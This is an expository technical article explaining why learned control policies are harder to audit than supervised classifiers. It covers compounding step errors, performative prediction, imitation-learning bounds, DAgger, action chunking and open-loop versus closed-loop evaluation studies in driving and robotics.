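# Why learned policies are harder to audit than supervised classifiers

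## How testing a policy differs from testing a classifier

A learned policy is a rule, produced by training, that maps what a system observes to its next action. Such policies steer cars, move robot arms, play games and, in language-model agents (language models that work in a loop), decide which software tool to call. A supervised classifier assigns a label to an input, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" to a chest X-ray. Auditing either one means gathering evidence about how often and how badly it will go wrong in use. Auditors have a standard procedure for classifiers, with a calculable margin of error. Results from the same procedure may be a poor guide to a policy's performance, because a policy's actions change the inputs it receives afterwards.

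### How an auditor tests a classifier

To test a classifier, an auditor runs it on labelled examples that the developers kept out of training and counts its errors. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI competitions, describes the conventional set-up, in which training and test examples come independently from a single distribution. Independence means that one test example gives no information about which others are in the set.

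An auditor can calculate the margin of error from the measured error rate and the sample size. For independent test items, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an error rate p measured on n items as √(p(1 − p)/n). A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. If a classifier mislabels 100 of 10,000 X-rays, its error rate is 1% and the standard error is √(0.01 × 0.99 / 10,000), or about 0.1 percentage points. The margin is therefore about ±0.2 points, so the auditor can report a rate between 0.8% and 1.2% without examining the inside of the network.

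This interval applies only to X-rays like those in the test. *New Report*, which the US standards agency NIST published in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across all similar questions, which is more uncertain. Neither figure applies to a hospital with different scanners or sicker patients. Testing a classifier for that hospital requires collecting X-rays there, which is laborious but simple in principle. The same X-rays can then be used to test any other classifier for that hospital, because a classifier's answers don't change the X-rays.

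### A lane-keeping car

A car whose only task is to stay in its lane can serve as an example. Ten times a second, a camera takes an image and a neural network turns it into a steering angle. The network is the policy and the steering angle is its *action*. The *state* is the car's whole situation at one moment, including its position in the lane, heading, speed and the traffic nearby; the camera image shows only part of it. One complete drive, on a road or in a simulator, is a *rollout*, or run. The number of steps in the run is its *horizon*, written T, so a 100-second drive has T = 1,000.

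Engineers can train this network in two main ways. In *behaviour cloning*, they record an expert, here a human driver, and use supervised learning to train the network to predict the expert's steering from each image. In *reinforcement learning*, the network steers during training, usually in a simulator. It receives a numerical reward, perhaps for each second it stays in the lane, and the training algorithm makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) describes behaviour cloning as the dominant approach for networks that drive from raw sensor input, and says it works quite well for lane following.

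The states a car encounters depend on who is steering. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write d_π for a policy's *induced state distribution*, the distribution of states over a run when policy π chooses every action. A careful human keeps the car near the middle of the lane, so nearly all the recorded images show the road from there. The network steers a little less well, so the car drifts and the camera shows the lane markings from positions the human seldom occupied. As Tampuu and colleagues point out, if the expert always drove near the centre, the training data contain no example of how to return there.

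An auditor can score the network in two ways. *Open-loop evaluation* replays the human's drive and compares the network's steering angle with the human's at each frame. The *step error*, ε, is the share of frames on which the two angles differ by more than some tolerance. The network's output doesn't affect the next frame, which comes from the human's drive. In *closed-loop evaluation*, the network steers the car, so its output affects the next frame. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also describes an intermediate method, non-reactive simulation on real driving logs, which lacks full interaction with other traffic but offers scale and real sensor data.

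### Four premises

The claim that policies are harder to audit than classifiers rests on four premises.

*A policy produces its own test inputs.* An open-loop test measures error over the expert's states, but the auditor wants the error over d_π. Ross and colleagues observe that when a system's dynamics are unknown and complex, nobody can compute d_π. The only way to sample from it is to run the policy, so no single test set can serve every policy the way the X-rays served every classifier. Each new version of the network induces its own distribution, and the states that the old version reached may be rare for the new one. The recorded answers also lose their value. Guan and colleagues note that once the car has left the human's path, the path the human went on to take may no longer be feasible or desirable.

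*Errors within a run are not independent.* An error at one step puts the car off-centre at the next, where the network has had less training and is more likely to err again. In the worst case, the expected number of errors grows with the square of the run's length. Dependence also makes the usual margin of error too small. Miller describes the same problem in language-model tests where several questions share a passage of text. One reading test has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Its standard error was 0.44 points under the formula for independent items, but 1.34 after a correction for the grouping, so the questions carried about as much information as a thousand independent ones. Steps in a run are related in a similar way to questions about one passage. If an auditor watches the car for 10,000 steps in ten runs of 1,000, the effective sample could be as small as ten.

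Harm often depends on a policy's behaviour over the whole run. In a drive of T = 1,000 steps with a step error of 1%, the network steers wrongly at ten steps. If those ten errors are scattered, they may cause a barely visible wobble. If they occur in a row and in the same direction, they amount to a full second of wrong steering, in which a car at motorway speed covers about 30 metres and may leave its lane. Accuracy is 99% in both cases. *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (Bharadhwaj, 2021) gives an example from robotics, in which a robot rewarded for putting a cup of water in the right place can earn that reward and still spill water on nearby electronics. The paper proposes that human auditors watch a run in stretches, mark each stretch as acceptable or not, and publish the fraction of acceptable stretches for each task. This method judges behaviour over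 time instead of single outputs, but the published fraction is still an average, so a run with 99 good stretches and one collision would score 99%.

*A closed-loop test needs an environment that responds to the policy.* An auditor can test the X-ray classifier with a file of images and a computer, but testing the car in closed loop requires a road with other drivers on it, or a simulator that reproduces how the car moves and how those drivers react. A road test exposes people to the policy's mistakes. According to Guan and colleagues, closed-loop simulation captures interaction and recovery, but it differs from the real world, involves randomness and requires a lot of computing. An auditor who relies on a simulator therefore has to assess the simulator too.

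Policies are harder to test than classifiers mostly because a policy influences its own inputs. Without that influence, an auditor could test the policy on a recording and would not need an environment that responds to its actions. A separate problem is that an average over steps can hide a harmful run of consecutive errors. This can happen even on a fixed sequence of inputs, but an auditor could correct for it with a better summary of the same data.

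### Classifiers that change their own data

One objection to the claim is that many classifiers influence their inputs too. A bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Performative Prediction* to introduce performative predictions, which influence the outcomes they predict. They argue that a model should be scored on the data that appear after its deployment, and they call its expected loss on those data the *performative risk*. This risk has the same form as a policy's error over its induced state distribution, because in both cases changing the model or policy changes the distribution that the auditor must sample.

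A small example in the paper shows how this affects an audit. Suppose that for one group of people an event has a 70% chance when no model is in use, and that each percentage point by which a prediction exceeds 50% raises the true chance by 0.2 points. On held-out data from before deployment, a prediction of 70% is exactly right. After deployment the true rate is 74%. The developers retrain and predict 74%, the rate moves to 74.8%, and further retraining settles at 75%, where prediction and outcome agree. However, a prediction of about 83% would have the lowest squared error after deployment. It overstates the true rate, which becomes about 77%, but it also moves that rate further from 50%, which makes outcomes easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, call improving the score by changing outcomes "steering", as opposed to learning.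 An auditor who looks only at the score after deployment cannot tell how much of it came from steering.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed a mathematical model of such a loop, in which one officer visits one of two areas each day. The chance of visiting an area is proportional to its recorded incidents, and the officer can add incidents only for the area visited. If a visit uncovers crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% of the time in the other, the system ends up sending every patrol to the second area, whereas a split proportional to those rates would send 47.6% of patrols to the first. An audit against newly recorded incidents would not detect this imbalance, because new incidents are recorded only where the patrols go.

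Reports from residents weaken the loop because they enter the record no matter where the officer is. Applying the paper's formula to the same two areas gives the first area 46.4% of patrols when residents' reports carry half the weight, which is close to the proportional share. It receives 29% when reports carry 5% of the weight, and only 9% when they carry 1%. In this model, a modest amount of data from outside the loop corrects most of the distortion, but the model is much simpler than any police force and assumes that both kinds of record reflect true crime rates.

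When a medical model's predictions guide treatment, its score can rise while patients do worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients and then decides to reserve it for those with the best predicted survival. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they lose the treatment, although fast-growing tumours respond better to it. In an invented example, the two groups are equal in size, and six-month survival under treatment is 70% for slow tumours and 50% for fast ones. Without treatment, survival with fast tumours falls to 30%. A common accuracy measure, the AUC, is the probability that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting half. Withholding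 treatment from the patients with fast tumours raises the AUC from 0.60 to 0.70 because they die sooner.

Acting on a prediction can also make it wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of this literature, cites models that predict which patients will return to hospital soon after discharge. A high-risk prediction triggers extra care, and when that care succeeds in preventing the return, the prediction turns out wrong. Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse a simplified setting in which the hospital treated either everyone or no one before deployment. In that setting, a change in AUC can reveal whether deployment did harm, but only if the auditor knows which policy the hospital followed and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad.

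Both policies and classifiers can affect their own future inputs, but the speed and scope of the effect usually differ. A self-driving car's steering changes the next camera image within a tenth of a second, in every run. A lending model affects its future inputs over months, through borrowers' behaviour and the next round of training, and a held-out test may describe the model well in the meantime. An X-ray classifier whose output nobody acts on has no feedback loop.

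### Policies that are easy to audit

Policies that make only one decision per run are nearly as easy to test as classifiers. No earlier action could have shaped the policy's input, so the induced state distribution is the distribution of starting situations, which is the same for every policy. An auditor can draw 10,000 independent situations and apply the formula for the margin. Testing is harder when no expert can supply the right answer, because the records then show only the result of the action somebody took, not the results of other actions.

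Feedback can remove errors as well as multiply them, so longer runs are not always worse. Suppose that the car's network steers back towards the centre, halving any offset at each step. A slip of 20 centimetres then shrinks to 10, then 5, and is negligible within a second. Developers of lane-keeping networks have trained this behaviour by shifting and rotating recorded images to look as if the car had drifted, and pairing them with steering that would bring it back. Tampuu and colleagues report that these artificial deviations were enough to stop errors from accumulating in lane keeping. The open-loop score may be a fair guide to such a car's performance. But to learn that the car recovers, the auditor lets it drift and watches what happens, which is a closed-loop test.

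Feedback loops around predictive models can also settle down. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) studies models that developers repeatedly retrain on data the models have influenced. He assumes that the average outcome is the sum of a fixed signal that does not depend on the model and the model's own prediction multiplied by a feedback strength β. Each retraining then multiplies the model's distance from its resting point by β. At β = 0.5, ten rounds reduce that distance about a thousandfold. If β is above 1, the distance grows, but a penalty on large predictions during training can bring the multiplier back below 1, however strong the feedback. The model then converges to a scaled copy of the fixed signal, so it ranks cases correctly, although its predictions may be too high or too low. The proof requires that some part of the outcomes not be influenced by the model. In the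 policing model, residents' reports play a similar role, and without them the patrols end up concentrated in one area.

### Use and training

All of these cases depend on how a model's output is used, and the training method does not determine that. Behaviour cloning is ordinary supervised learning. Ross and colleagues describe the usual approach as training "a classifier or regressor" to predict what an expert does. Suppose a researcher uses the lane-keeping network to label archived dashcam images with the angle a human would choose. Testing it on ten thousand independent images gives a valid error rate and margin of error. If an engineer then connects the same network, with the same weights, to a steering column, the error rate is still correct for the archive, but it does not estimate how often the car will leave its lane.

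Perdomo and colleagues note that any case of performative prediction can be recast as a reinforcement-learning problem, or as its one-step version, a contextual bandit. Even a lending model trained by supervised learning may therefore need the same kind of audit as a policy. The training method still affects which faults are likely. A cloned policy may never have learned to recover from its mistakes, while a policy trained by reinforcement learning has practised on states its own actions produced, but may have learned to maximise a badly chosen reward. Whichever method was used, an auditor who wants to know what the system will do in use has to test it with its outputs affecting its later inputs, or find evidence that this effect is too weak to matter.

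## Theory: how errors per step grow over a run

Theorists have worked out how much performance a policy can lose over a whole run because of small mistakes. Their results range from a loss that doesn't grow with the length of the run to one that grows exponentially. Much of the difference comes from what they assume about the steps after a mistake, and from whether they measure the error per step on the expert's states or on the policy's own.

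### When one mistake ends the run

In the simplest model, each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the run. The chance of completing T steps is then p^T. Setting this equal to a target success rate s gives the longest run that the policy can complete at that rate:

T = ln s / ln p

For a 50% success rate, T is about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and about 693 at p = 0.999, so cutting the step error tenfold lets the policy complete about ten times as many steps. For a 99% success rate, T is only about 10 steps at p = 0.999. To complete 1,000 steps at that success rate, the policy needs a step error of about one in 100,000.

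An auditor could test such a policy step by step or run by run. After about 300,000 independent decisions without an error, the auditor could be 95% confident that the error rate per step is below one in 100,000. After about 300 complete runs without a failure, the auditor could be equally confident that the policy succeeds in at least 99% of runs. Both tests need the same number of steps, because 300 runs of 1,000 steps contain 300,000 decisions. Testing whole runs is safer because the result holds even if the steps within a run are not independent.

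The model leaves out recovery, so it overestimates the risk of failure for a car that can steer back to the centre of its lane. It also overestimates the risk if mistakes cluster in a few difficult runs, because the other runs then contain fewer of them. Researchers have compared the model's predictions with how often language-model agents succeed at tasks of different lengths.

### The quadratic bound

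A more general analysis counts the cost of the steps that follow a mistake. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the car is outside its lane and 0 if it is inside. J(π) is the expected total cost of a T-step run under policy π, and J(π*) is the same quantity for the expert. In 2010 Ross and Bagnell proved a bound, which Ross and colleagues restate, for a policy that disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits:

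J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

A short proof, for a deterministic policy and expert, compares two runs. Both start in the same state and meet the same chance events, such as gusts of wind, but the expert controls one and the policy controls the other. The runs are identical until the policy first chooses a different action, so this first disagreement happens in a state that the expert's run also reaches. The expected number of disagreements along the expert's run is Tε, so the chance of at least one is at most Tε. The policy's run can have a higher cost only if there is a disagreement, and then by at most T, because no run's cost can exceed T. The expected extra cost is therefore at most T²ε.

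A policy that never recovers comes close to this. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives the calculation. If the chance of a mistake is ε at each step until the first one, the first mistake falls at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and the policy then errs at all T − t + 1 steps from t onward. For ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the expected number of mistakes is about 368.

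A policy that sometimes gets back on track by luck can do nearly as badly. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which a model predicts a sequence one item at a time. During training it receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own previous prediction. The expected number of mistakes over T items is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

This formula applies when a model predicts each item in a sequence of zeros and ones from the one before. After a slip, its predictions stay wrong until another slip reverses the first. The chance that item t is wrong is (1 − (1 − 2ε)^t) / 2, and adding up these chances gives the formula. With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the expected number of mistakes is 500 − 216.3 + 0.5, or about 284. If mistakes did not feed back, it would be 1. The model would therefore score 99.9% on an open-loop test, which supplies the correct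 previous item every time, but get 28% of its items wrong in use.

The table gives the expected number of mistakes, or of steps spent lost, for a step error of 0.001.

| Steps in the run | No feedback | Kääriäinen's sequence | Policy that never recovers | T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 368 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 4,750 | 9,001 | 100,000 |

Growth is roughly quadratic only while Tε is well below 1. In longer runs it becomes linear, but by then about half the items in Kääriäinen's sequence are wrong, and the policy that never recovers spends nearly all its time lost. The bound is uninformative once Tε reaches 1, because it then allows the maximum possible cost.

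Ross and Bagnell gave an example of an imitation problem in which the shortfall grows quadratically with the length of the run. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the example assumes a policy with step error ε, although behaviour cloning would learn that task perfectly from a single demonstration. They therefore studied how quickly the shortfall can decrease as the number of demonstrations, N, increases. For tasks with |S| possible states and runs of T steps, they proved that no learning method can guarantee a worst-case shortfall below a constant times |S|T²/N. If the run doubles in length, keeping this bound the same takes four times as many demonstrations. The bound holds even if the learner can ask the expert what to do in the states it visits, because it still has no information about the states it has never visited.

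Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, found the same pattern for tasks with no fixed end. A reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its value in these tasks, so the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps at γ = 0.99. For behaviour cloning, the worst-case shortfall grows with the square of this horizon. It grows only linearly for adversarial imitation, in which a second network is trained to distinguish the policy's states and actions from the expert's, and the policy is trained to make them indistinguishable. The two bounds start from different error measures. Adversarial imitation's training error already covers the states that the policy reaches, whereas cloning's covers only the expert's states. Xu and colleagues do not conclude that adversarial imitation is better overall.

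### Error on the policy's own states

Ross and colleagues proved a tighter bound for an ε measured over the policy's induced state distribution, d_π. It uses a number u, the recoverability of the task: the most that one wrong action can add to the expected cost of the rest of the run if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The bound is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

The proof changes the expert's run into the policy's run one step at a time. Let π_{1:t} be a driver that follows the policy for the first t steps and the expert from then on. The expert drives throughout when t = 0, and the policy does when t = T. The difference J(π) − J(π*) is therefore the sum, over t from 1 to T, of J(π_{1:t}) − J(π_{1:t−1}). The two drivers in each term reach step t with the same distribution of states, because the policy has chosen every action so far. At step t, one takes the policy's action and the other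 takes the expert's, and then both follow the expert. Their costs are equal if the two actions agree and differ by at most u if they don't. Each term is at most u times the chance of a disagreement at step t, and the T chances add up to Tε.

On a wide, empty road, u is small. If a bad steering command adds at most 20 steps outside the lane before a human brings the car back, u is 20. On a mountain road with no barrier, one bad command can send the car off the road for the rest of the run, so u can be as large as T and the bound is again T²ε. If the only cost is disagreement with the expert, u is at most 1.

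The assurance an auditor gives by reporting a step error of 0.001 over 1,000 steps therefore depends on which states the error was measured on. If it was measured on the expert's states, the policy could still fail completely. An error of 0.001 on the policy's own states, with u = 20, limits the expected extra cost to 20 steps out of 1,000. A policy that cannot recover would have a high step error on its own states, because it would keep disagreeing with the expert after its first mistake.

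The better guarantee requires more work, because the auditor has to run the policy and then find an expert who can say what to do in the states it reached, including some that no competent driver would get into. The auditor also needs a value for u, which is a maximum over all the states the policy might reach, so a single dangerous bend can determine it for the whole route.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues turned this analysis into a training method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. For the lane-keeping car it works as follows:

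1. Engineers train a first network by behaviour cloning on a human's driving.
2. The network drives, and the human labels each image it met with the angle that they would have chosen.
3. Engineers add these labelled images to the earlier data and retrain the network on everything.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, and keep the network that does best in validation.

By step 2 the car has drifted in a way specific to this network, so the new labels show how to return from there. The expert can also share control by choosing some of the actions in early rounds, when a poor network would reach states that a better one never would. Ross and colleagues report that the version without this sharing often works best.

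Their guarantee treats each round as a test of the current policy on the states it visits. Retraining on all the data so far is a *no-regret* rule, which means that over many rounds the average error of the successive policies approaches ε_N, the average error of the single policy that would have done best on all the rounds together. At least one of the successive policies must do as well as their average, so its error on the states it visits is close to ε_N and its extra cost is at most about uTε_N plus a constant.

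This guarantee requires the number of rounds to grow roughly in proportion to uT. It also requires the training loss to be strongly convex, which is not generally true for neural networks. It applies to the best policy in the sequence, which may not be the last one. If no policy in the class can imitate the expert well on all the accumulated states, ε_N is large and the guarantee is weak.

An auditor can also use the labels from step 2 of DAgger, which measure the current network's error on its own states if that network chose all the actions. They don't measure the retrained network's error, so the final network needs one more round of driving and labelling.

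### Cloning with logarithmic loss

The quadratic bound long suggested that behaviour cloning was bound to do badly in long runs. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that it need not. They study cloning with *logarithmic loss*, the usual training objective for language models, which penalises a policy by the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the expert's action. Suppose that the total reward for a run lies between 0 and R, that the expert is deterministic, and that the developers choose from a finite set Π of candidate policies using n expert runs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the cloned policy's expected reward then falls short of the expert's by at most

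8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

The formula does not include the length of the run. With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, it gives about 140R/n, so ten thousand demonstrations would limit the shortfall to about 1.4% of the maximum reward, whether a run has 100 steps or 100,000.

The result depends on three assumptions. The expert's own policy must be among the candidates, a condition called *realizability*. The policy must use the same parameters at every step, because otherwise ln|Π|, the log of the number of candidates, grows in proportion to T. The total reward must also have a fixed limit, such as a single point for finishing the task. If the policy can earn up to one point per step, R equals T and the shortfall can grow linearly. With both per-step rewards and separate parameters for each step, the growth is quadratic again, which agrees with the result from Rajaraman and colleagues.

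The proof works with whole runs. Adding up the logarithmic loss over the steps of a run gives the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy would take all the expert's actions, so minimising this sum fits the distribution of complete runs. Let q be the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert at least once in a run. The expert's run and the policy's run are the same until the first disagreement, so q is the same whichever is in control, and the change in state distribution adds nothing to the bound. The shortfall is at most Rq, and training on n runs reduces q to the order of ln|Π|/n. The older analysis applied a limit of that size to the average error per step, so it had to multiply by T to get a bound for a whole run.

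The inequality also lets auditors use an open-loop test to bound a policy's closed-loop shortfall, without running the policy. If the policy matches a deterministic expert at every step of 300 held-out runs, then with 95% confidence, q is below about 1% and the shortfall is below about 1% of R. But few policies would pass. A policy that errs independently at each step with probability 0.001 would disagree with the expert at least once in 63% of 1,000-step runs, and the test also counts harmless disagreements.

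Under weaker assumptions, the guarantees depend on the horizon again. If the expert sometimes acts at random, as people do, the shortfall shrinks only as 1/√n, and with per-step rewards the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T². If none of the candidate policies matches the expert and the best one disagrees with it on a fraction ε₀ of steps, the standard bound for cloning that minimises disagreements gains a term proportional to RTε₀. This term cannot be improved in general, and more demonstrations do not reduce it.

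In experiments, Foster and colleagues ensured realizability by using a trained network as the expert and giving the imitator the same architecture. The shortfall did not grow significantly with the length of the run in a simulated walking task or the Atari game Beamrider, but it did grow in a task where the network had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. Longer sequences required a more complex expert policy, so the set of candidate policies had to be larger. Nobody can guarantee that a given network can represent a human driver's behaviour, so an auditor of a self-driving car should not rely on the horizon-free bound.

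Foster and colleagues also proved that, under their assumptions, asking the expert for labels during training cannot improve the dependence on T in general. It can still help in other ways, as in a two-step task they construct, where the expert's first move is very hard to imitate but a poor first move is easy to correct. DAgger learns the correction from a few runs, while a learner that has only the expert's recordings must learn the difficult first move.

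### Exponential growth with continuous actions

Steering angles and motor commands vary continuously, and the theoretical result for such actions is much worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies systems that are *exponentially stable*, meaning that if two copies start in slightly different states and receive the same inputs, the difference between them shrinks exponentially. The paper assumes this stability both when the inputs ignore the system's state and when the expert controls the system. One would expect small mistakes to die out under these conditions.

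They nevertheless construct a family of tasks in which a learner can achieve a small error ε_n on the expert's states, but the error of any *simple* policy in use is at least a constant times 1.05^T × ε_n, up to a fixed cap. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 when T is 100 steps and 17,000 when T is 200. A simple policy has no memory, its average action varies smoothly with the current state, and any randomness in its actions is the same in every state. The result applies to every training method that uses only recorded demonstrations, including reinforcement learning from recorded data.

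The core of the proof is a pair of systems that the demonstrations cannot tell apart. The state has two coordinates, x and y, and the policy adds an input to each. Choosing 0.2 for the construction's one free parameter gives these rules for the next value of x:

- System A: 1.2x + 0.3y + input
- System B: −0.95x + 0.3y + input

Both systems are stable when the inputs are zero. In system A, x would grow by 20% a step on its own, but its interaction with y prevents this. Each system has its own expert. Both experts use the input −0.3y to cancel the effect of y on x, and each adds a multiple of x that suits its system, −1.2x in system A and +0.95x in system B. In the demonstrations that start near the origin, x is always zero, so the two systems look identical, as do the two experts.

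An imitator learns to apply −0.3y. Near the origin, any smooth policy also behaves as if it added some fixed multiple a of x. The next x is (1.2 + a)x in system A and (−0.95 + a)x in system B. For x to shrink, a must be between −2.2 and −0.2 in system A but between −0.05 and 1.95 in system B, and no value satisfies both. With the best compromise, −0.125, x still grows by 7.5% a step in either system, which multiplies a small initial error by nearly 1,400 in 100 steps. The initial error comes from a separate starting region, where the expert's action is a complicated function that the imitator can learn only approximately. Applying no input would be safe in both systems, but it would not imitate the expert.

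Simchowitz and colleagues trained policies on a task of this kind. The loss on held-out expert data kept falling during training while closed-loop performance worsened, so an auditor who ranked the saved versions by validation loss would have preferred the worse ones. Purely random inputs did better than any of the learned policies because the system's own stability damped the effects of those inputs.

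Worst-case error can grow even faster if the system is unstable without its expert. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that, in such systems with enough dimensions, error can grow in proportion to 2^T, up to a cap, for any policy learned only from the expert's demonstrations, including policies with memory.

### Why the two results are compatible

The logarithmic-loss theorem requires the policy to match the expert's actions exactly in nearly every run. A language model chooses from a finite vocabulary, so an exact match is possible. A network that predicts a steering angle of 2.01° when the human chose 2.00° makes a negligible error by the measure Simchowitz and colleagues use, but this counts as a full disagreement in the theorem of Foster and colleagues. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a learner can estimate a simple continuous function to within about 1/n from n exact samples and still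 almost never predict its value exactly. For such a policy q is 1, so the bound Rq holds but doesn't rule out complete failure.

Rounding the angles to the nearest tenth of a degree would make exact matches possible again, but it would also introduce a rounding error at every step, which can grow exponentially like any other small error.

Simchowitz and colleagues also show that continuous errors stay under control if the learned policy itself stabilises the real system. The error in use is then at most a fixed multiple of the total error on the expert's states, and the multiple does not depend on T. The pair of systems shows that it is not enough for the expert to stabilise the system. An auditor therefore needs evidence about the learned policy and the real system together, which formal methods aim to provide by calculating how the set of reachable states grows.

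### Richer policies and wider data

Policies outside the simple class can avoid exponential growth in the pair of systems. In an example from Simchowitz and colleagues, one system multiplies a coordinate x by r at each step and the other multiplies it by −r, where r is above 1 and the policy does not know the sign. A policy that alternates between the inputs −rx and +rx will bring x to zero within two steps in either system. A policy that chooses between those inputs at random will also do so eventually, although each wrong guess multiplies the size of x by 2r. A policy can also work out the sign by remembering how the system responded to earlier inputs.

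Better data can make such devices unnecessary. If the expert's states spread in every direction around the usual path, the demonstrations show how to respond to a deviation. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that, in this case, the error of plain cloning with smooth policies grows at most linearly with T, as long as the expert stabilises the system.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, give a practical way to collect such data. In some demonstrations, engineers add random noise to the expert's actions as the robot carries them out, but record the actions the expert intended. The robot strays a little, and the data show the expert's correction. The other demonstrations have no noise, because training only on noisy runs would teach the policy about a slightly wrong path. With an equal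 mixture, the bound on the squared error over a run is proportional to T times the error on the training distribution, even for systems that are unstable without the expert. The engineers collect all the data before training, so unlike in DAgger, they never have to run an imperfect policy. In simulated running tasks, the method performed about as well as DAgger.

### Action chunking

Many robot policies predict a *chunk* of several actions from one observation and carry out some or all of them before looking again. Zhang and colleagues proved that this can also prevent exponential growth if the system is stable on its own. While a chunk is running, the policy does not react to the state, so it cannot amplify a deviation, and the system's stability shrinks it. If the chunk is long enough, the shrinkage outweighs anything the next prediction adds, and the error in use is at most a constant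 multiple of the error on the expert's data, however long the run. Suppose that deviations shrink by 10% a step and that each new prediction can enlarge them up to twentyfold. A chunk of 29 steps would be enough, since 20 × 0.9^29 is about 0.94. The policy must carry out all 29 actions to get this protection, rather than predict 29 and use only the first.

Their experiments agree with the theory's main condition. In a simulated tool-hanging task, a low-level controller moved the arm to each commanded position, which made the system approximately stable, and executing slightly longer chunks of actions sharply raised the success rate. In a simulated running task without such a controller, chunking severely hurt performance.

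The low-level controller also affects the audit. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) analyses a common type of controller, which pulls the arm towards the commanded position with adjustable stiffness and damping. The bound on the chance of failure depends on the validation loss multiplied by how much the controller amplifies errors. In a simple version of the system, position errors increase with stiffness and decrease with damping. A policy with a lower validation loss can therefore do worse on a stiff, lightly damped arm than a policy with a higher loss does on a softer one. An audit result from one controller setting may not apply to another.

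It is less clear whether stability explains why chunking succeeds on real tasks. The usual argument, which *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) summarises, is that longer chunks mean fewer decisions and so a shorter effective horizon. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested this argument in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, using 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. They compared chunking with a *delayed* policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. The delayed policy did as well or better on average, although it made as many decisions as an ordinary policy. A shorter horizon therefore cannot be the main reason chunking improves performance.

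Lazzati and colleagues offer other explanations for the gain from chunking. Human actions depend partly on what the person saw earlier. In these data, the observation from ten steps before an action predicted it better than the current observation did. Acting on old observations also makes a policy less sensitive to its own recent mistakes. In some tasks these effects did not account for the whole gain, and a chunking policy also seemed to benefit from having learned many different time lags, much as an average of several models is more reliable than one.

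In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) measured whether errors grow or shrink in twelve simulated robot manipulation tasks. At many points, Goyal added a small error to one action, usually about as large as the policy's typical mistake, and tracked the resulting deviation. Goyal tested this both with the robot carrying out the rest of its planned actions without looking again and with the policy choosing a new action at every step. Most measurements were too small or too uncertain to classify. Among the planned-action measurements that could be classified, growth was more common than shrinkage. In human demonstrations of three of the tasks, the median growth rates were between 0.9% and 1.7% a step, which would enlarge a deviation by roughly 25% to 50% over 24 steps.

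Few deviations clearly shrank, so the whole system often seems to lack the stability that the chunking theorem requires. Choosing a new action at every step rarely turned growth into clear shrinkage either. An auditor with a simulator could use the same method to find where in a task a policy's typical mistakes grow. But deviations grew fastest at the start, so a short test can greatly overstate how far they will grow over a longer stretch.

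## Experiments: step-by-step accuracy against driving and robot performance

According to the theorems, a small error per step can have almost no effect on a run or can ruin it. To test what happens in practice, researchers have scored the same policies in open loop and in closed loop and correlated the two sets of scores. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, while Spearman's, written ρ, compares only their rankings. Both range from −1 to 1. A useful error measure should have a strong negative correlation with performance, since less error should mean better driving. Many papers leave out the minus sign.

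### Steering error and success in simulated towns

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) is the founding study, and it used CARLA, a driving simulator. Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 networks to predict a steering angle from a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left at the next intersection". The demonstrations came from an automated driver that had access to the map and the exact position of every car and pedestrian. The networks differed in the amount of training data, from 0.2 to 80 hours, and in depth, loss function and other settings. In the open-loop test, they compared each network's steering with the automated driver's on recorded drives. In the closed-loop test, each network attempted 25 trips through traffic. The main results come from a town and weather that were absent from the training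 data.

Codevilla and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.39 between mean squared steering error and success rate among the half of the models with the lower error. A straight line fitted to these steering errors accounts for about 15% of the variation in success (0.39²). Narrowing the range of errors tends to weaken a correlation, but an auditor usually has to choose among models that already look good.

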